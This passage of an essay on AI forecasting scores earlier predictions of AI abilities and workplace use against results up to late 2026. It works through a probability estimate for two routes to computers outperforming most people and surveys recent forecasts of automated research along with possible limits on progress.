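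Nobody can score the answers exactly, because progress didn't stop. But Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The models in use by then were much better than the ones AM had in mind, and assisting with a task is less than automating it, so Dagon's estimate of a few percent looks about right, or even a little high. Kokotajlo was talking about ability, and his answer has held up well too. Developers did train models directly on useful tasks, and the models became much better at them, although much of that training was practice rather than imitation.

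Kokotajlo had also published a year-by-year forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate up to early 2025, with a few errors. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. One of his collaborators wrote that assessment, but anyone can check the individual predictions.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

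In October 2026, Todd scored a larger set of forecasts, including his own, against what happened in the previous 18 months. Some came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same precise questions of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
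| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
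| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd was more optimistic than most of them, but he also underestimated progress on the two tests. Nearly everyone was wrong about mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict this kind of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

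Leaders of AI companies erred slightly in the other direction. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was between six and 18 months. Some of their forecasts are also plans that they can help carry out. OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and it met this goal with a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

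Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the faster new one, but the faster one continued. He also thought in percentage points instead of ratios. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, adding another two points gives 6%, while doubling it again gives 8%. Low scores on new tests often grow more like the doubling sequence, until they approach 100%.

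A different selection of forecasts gives a different result. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The misses were predictions that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The site counted the fifth, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as a success. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so the site was bound to find more that came too early. But three of its four misses concern what happens at work, where progress has been slower than on tests.

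### Ability and use at work

In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will actually be doing much of it. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The *diffusion gap* is his term for the delay between AGI and AI actually doing half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

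Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Alexander expects AI to spread faster, partly because a capable enough agent could do much of the work of setting it up and training staff, which people have to do for computers. He expects regulation to be the main thing that slows it down.

Forecasts of AI use and its effect on economic growth have been fairly modest. Portfolio reports that the experts on LEAP expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public expects 10%. Another survey asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about economic growth under three speeds of AI progress. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, all the groups except AI industry insiders thought the economy would grow by no more than 4% a year even if AI advanced rapidly. Under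 moderate progress, they expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth.

So far, cautious forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate than cautious forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most of the other forecasters he scored correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Malone and colleagues' view that AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment has also held up for six years.

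Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because whether people can use an agent depends on much besides the agent's ability. This is a good reason to doubt that employment will change suddenly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that computers will outperform most people, which could happen while employers are still deciding whether to buy them.

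### What the argument from imitation adds to a forecast

Someone who wants to turn the six premises into a probability can treat premise 6 as a deadline. Choose a year, and suppose that each of the other five premises has an 80% chance of holding by then, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A sceptic might conclude that computers have only a 33% chance of outperforming most people by that year. But this is the chance that they will get there by imitating recorded computer use. Suppose a second route, such as language pretraining followed by practice in replicas of software, has a 50% chance of succeeding by the same year. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

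1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

Doubts about imitation then affect the forecast less than one might expect. If weak results on long tasks lowered the probability of premise 4 from 80% to 20%, the first route's probability would fall to 8%, but the total would fall only to 54%.

The routes aren't really independent, because both need premise 1, that people can do most cognitive tasks through a computer. Taking this into account, and keeping each route's own chance the same:

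1. Premise 1 holds with a probability of 80%.
2. If it holds, the imitation route succeeds with a probability of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.
3. The second route succeeds 50% of the time overall and never without premise 1, so if premise 1 holds, its chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.
4. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8 × (1 − 0.59 × 0.375) ≈ 0.62.

That is only four points lower, but the routes share more than premise 1. Both depend on a large supply of chips, and a shortage or an international pause would delay both. In the weaker version of the argument, both also start from the same language models. If the imitation route could succeed only when the other did, adding it would leave the total at 50%.

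The success of one route can also make the other less likely to succeed. If practice goes well, developers have less reason to collect recordings, so imitation may fail in the same cases where practice succeeds. If the two never succeeded together, the total probability would be 83%. Anyone who multiplies premises together therefore has to estimate how the routes are related as well as how likely each is.

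### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts use a wide range of milestones:

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| US workers, published October 2026 | AI able to do at least 80% of their own current work | 5% of them expect it by 2030 |
| Anthropic staff, published October 2026 | The same | Over half of them expect it by 2030 |
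| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Company goal for March 2028 |

The survey of workers and Anthropic staff is from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The two groups do different jobs, so they may both be right. Much of the work at an AI company is programming and analysis, while many US workers drive, cook or care for people.

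The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a far higher standard than outperforming the median adult. Its members think an earlier step, an AI researcher better than any human, will probably arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eli Lifland of the project saying that his median for this step had been about 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

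The project's dates have moved back and forth. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, reports that by December 2025 the project's model gave May 2031 for a fully automated programmer and July 2034 for superintelligence, after the group took more account of limits on power, data centres and chips. Less than a year later its members were back to 2027, this time for automated research. These milestones differ, but swings this large suggest that the exact years deserve little trust.

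The latest change followed a METR report on Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and found no sign of a serious bottleneck. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, now at METR, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If AI can speed up AI research, the doubling time used in a forecast may keep shrinking.

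The best evidence for later dates comes from real work. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied. Going from his estimate of 16 minutes to an eight-hour workday requires about five doublings. That would take a year and a half at METR's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, but more than three years at eight months per doubling. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell which pace is right.

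Physical limits could also slow progress. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described it as plausible that progress to 2030 would stop, slow, continue or accelerate. The report listed energy, good data and chip production among the possible constraints. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. Such a shortage would also slow algorithmic progress if recent advances depended on having plenty of computers for experiments.

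Alexander also suggests that improving models may be harder at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. This would delay an AI that beats leading experts more than one that beats most people. He also worries that agents at any level of skill may be held back if they cannot keep learning. A new employee remembers last month's mistakes and gradually learns how a particular office works, and written notes may be a poor substitute for that.

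People could also choose to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its members are calling for one.
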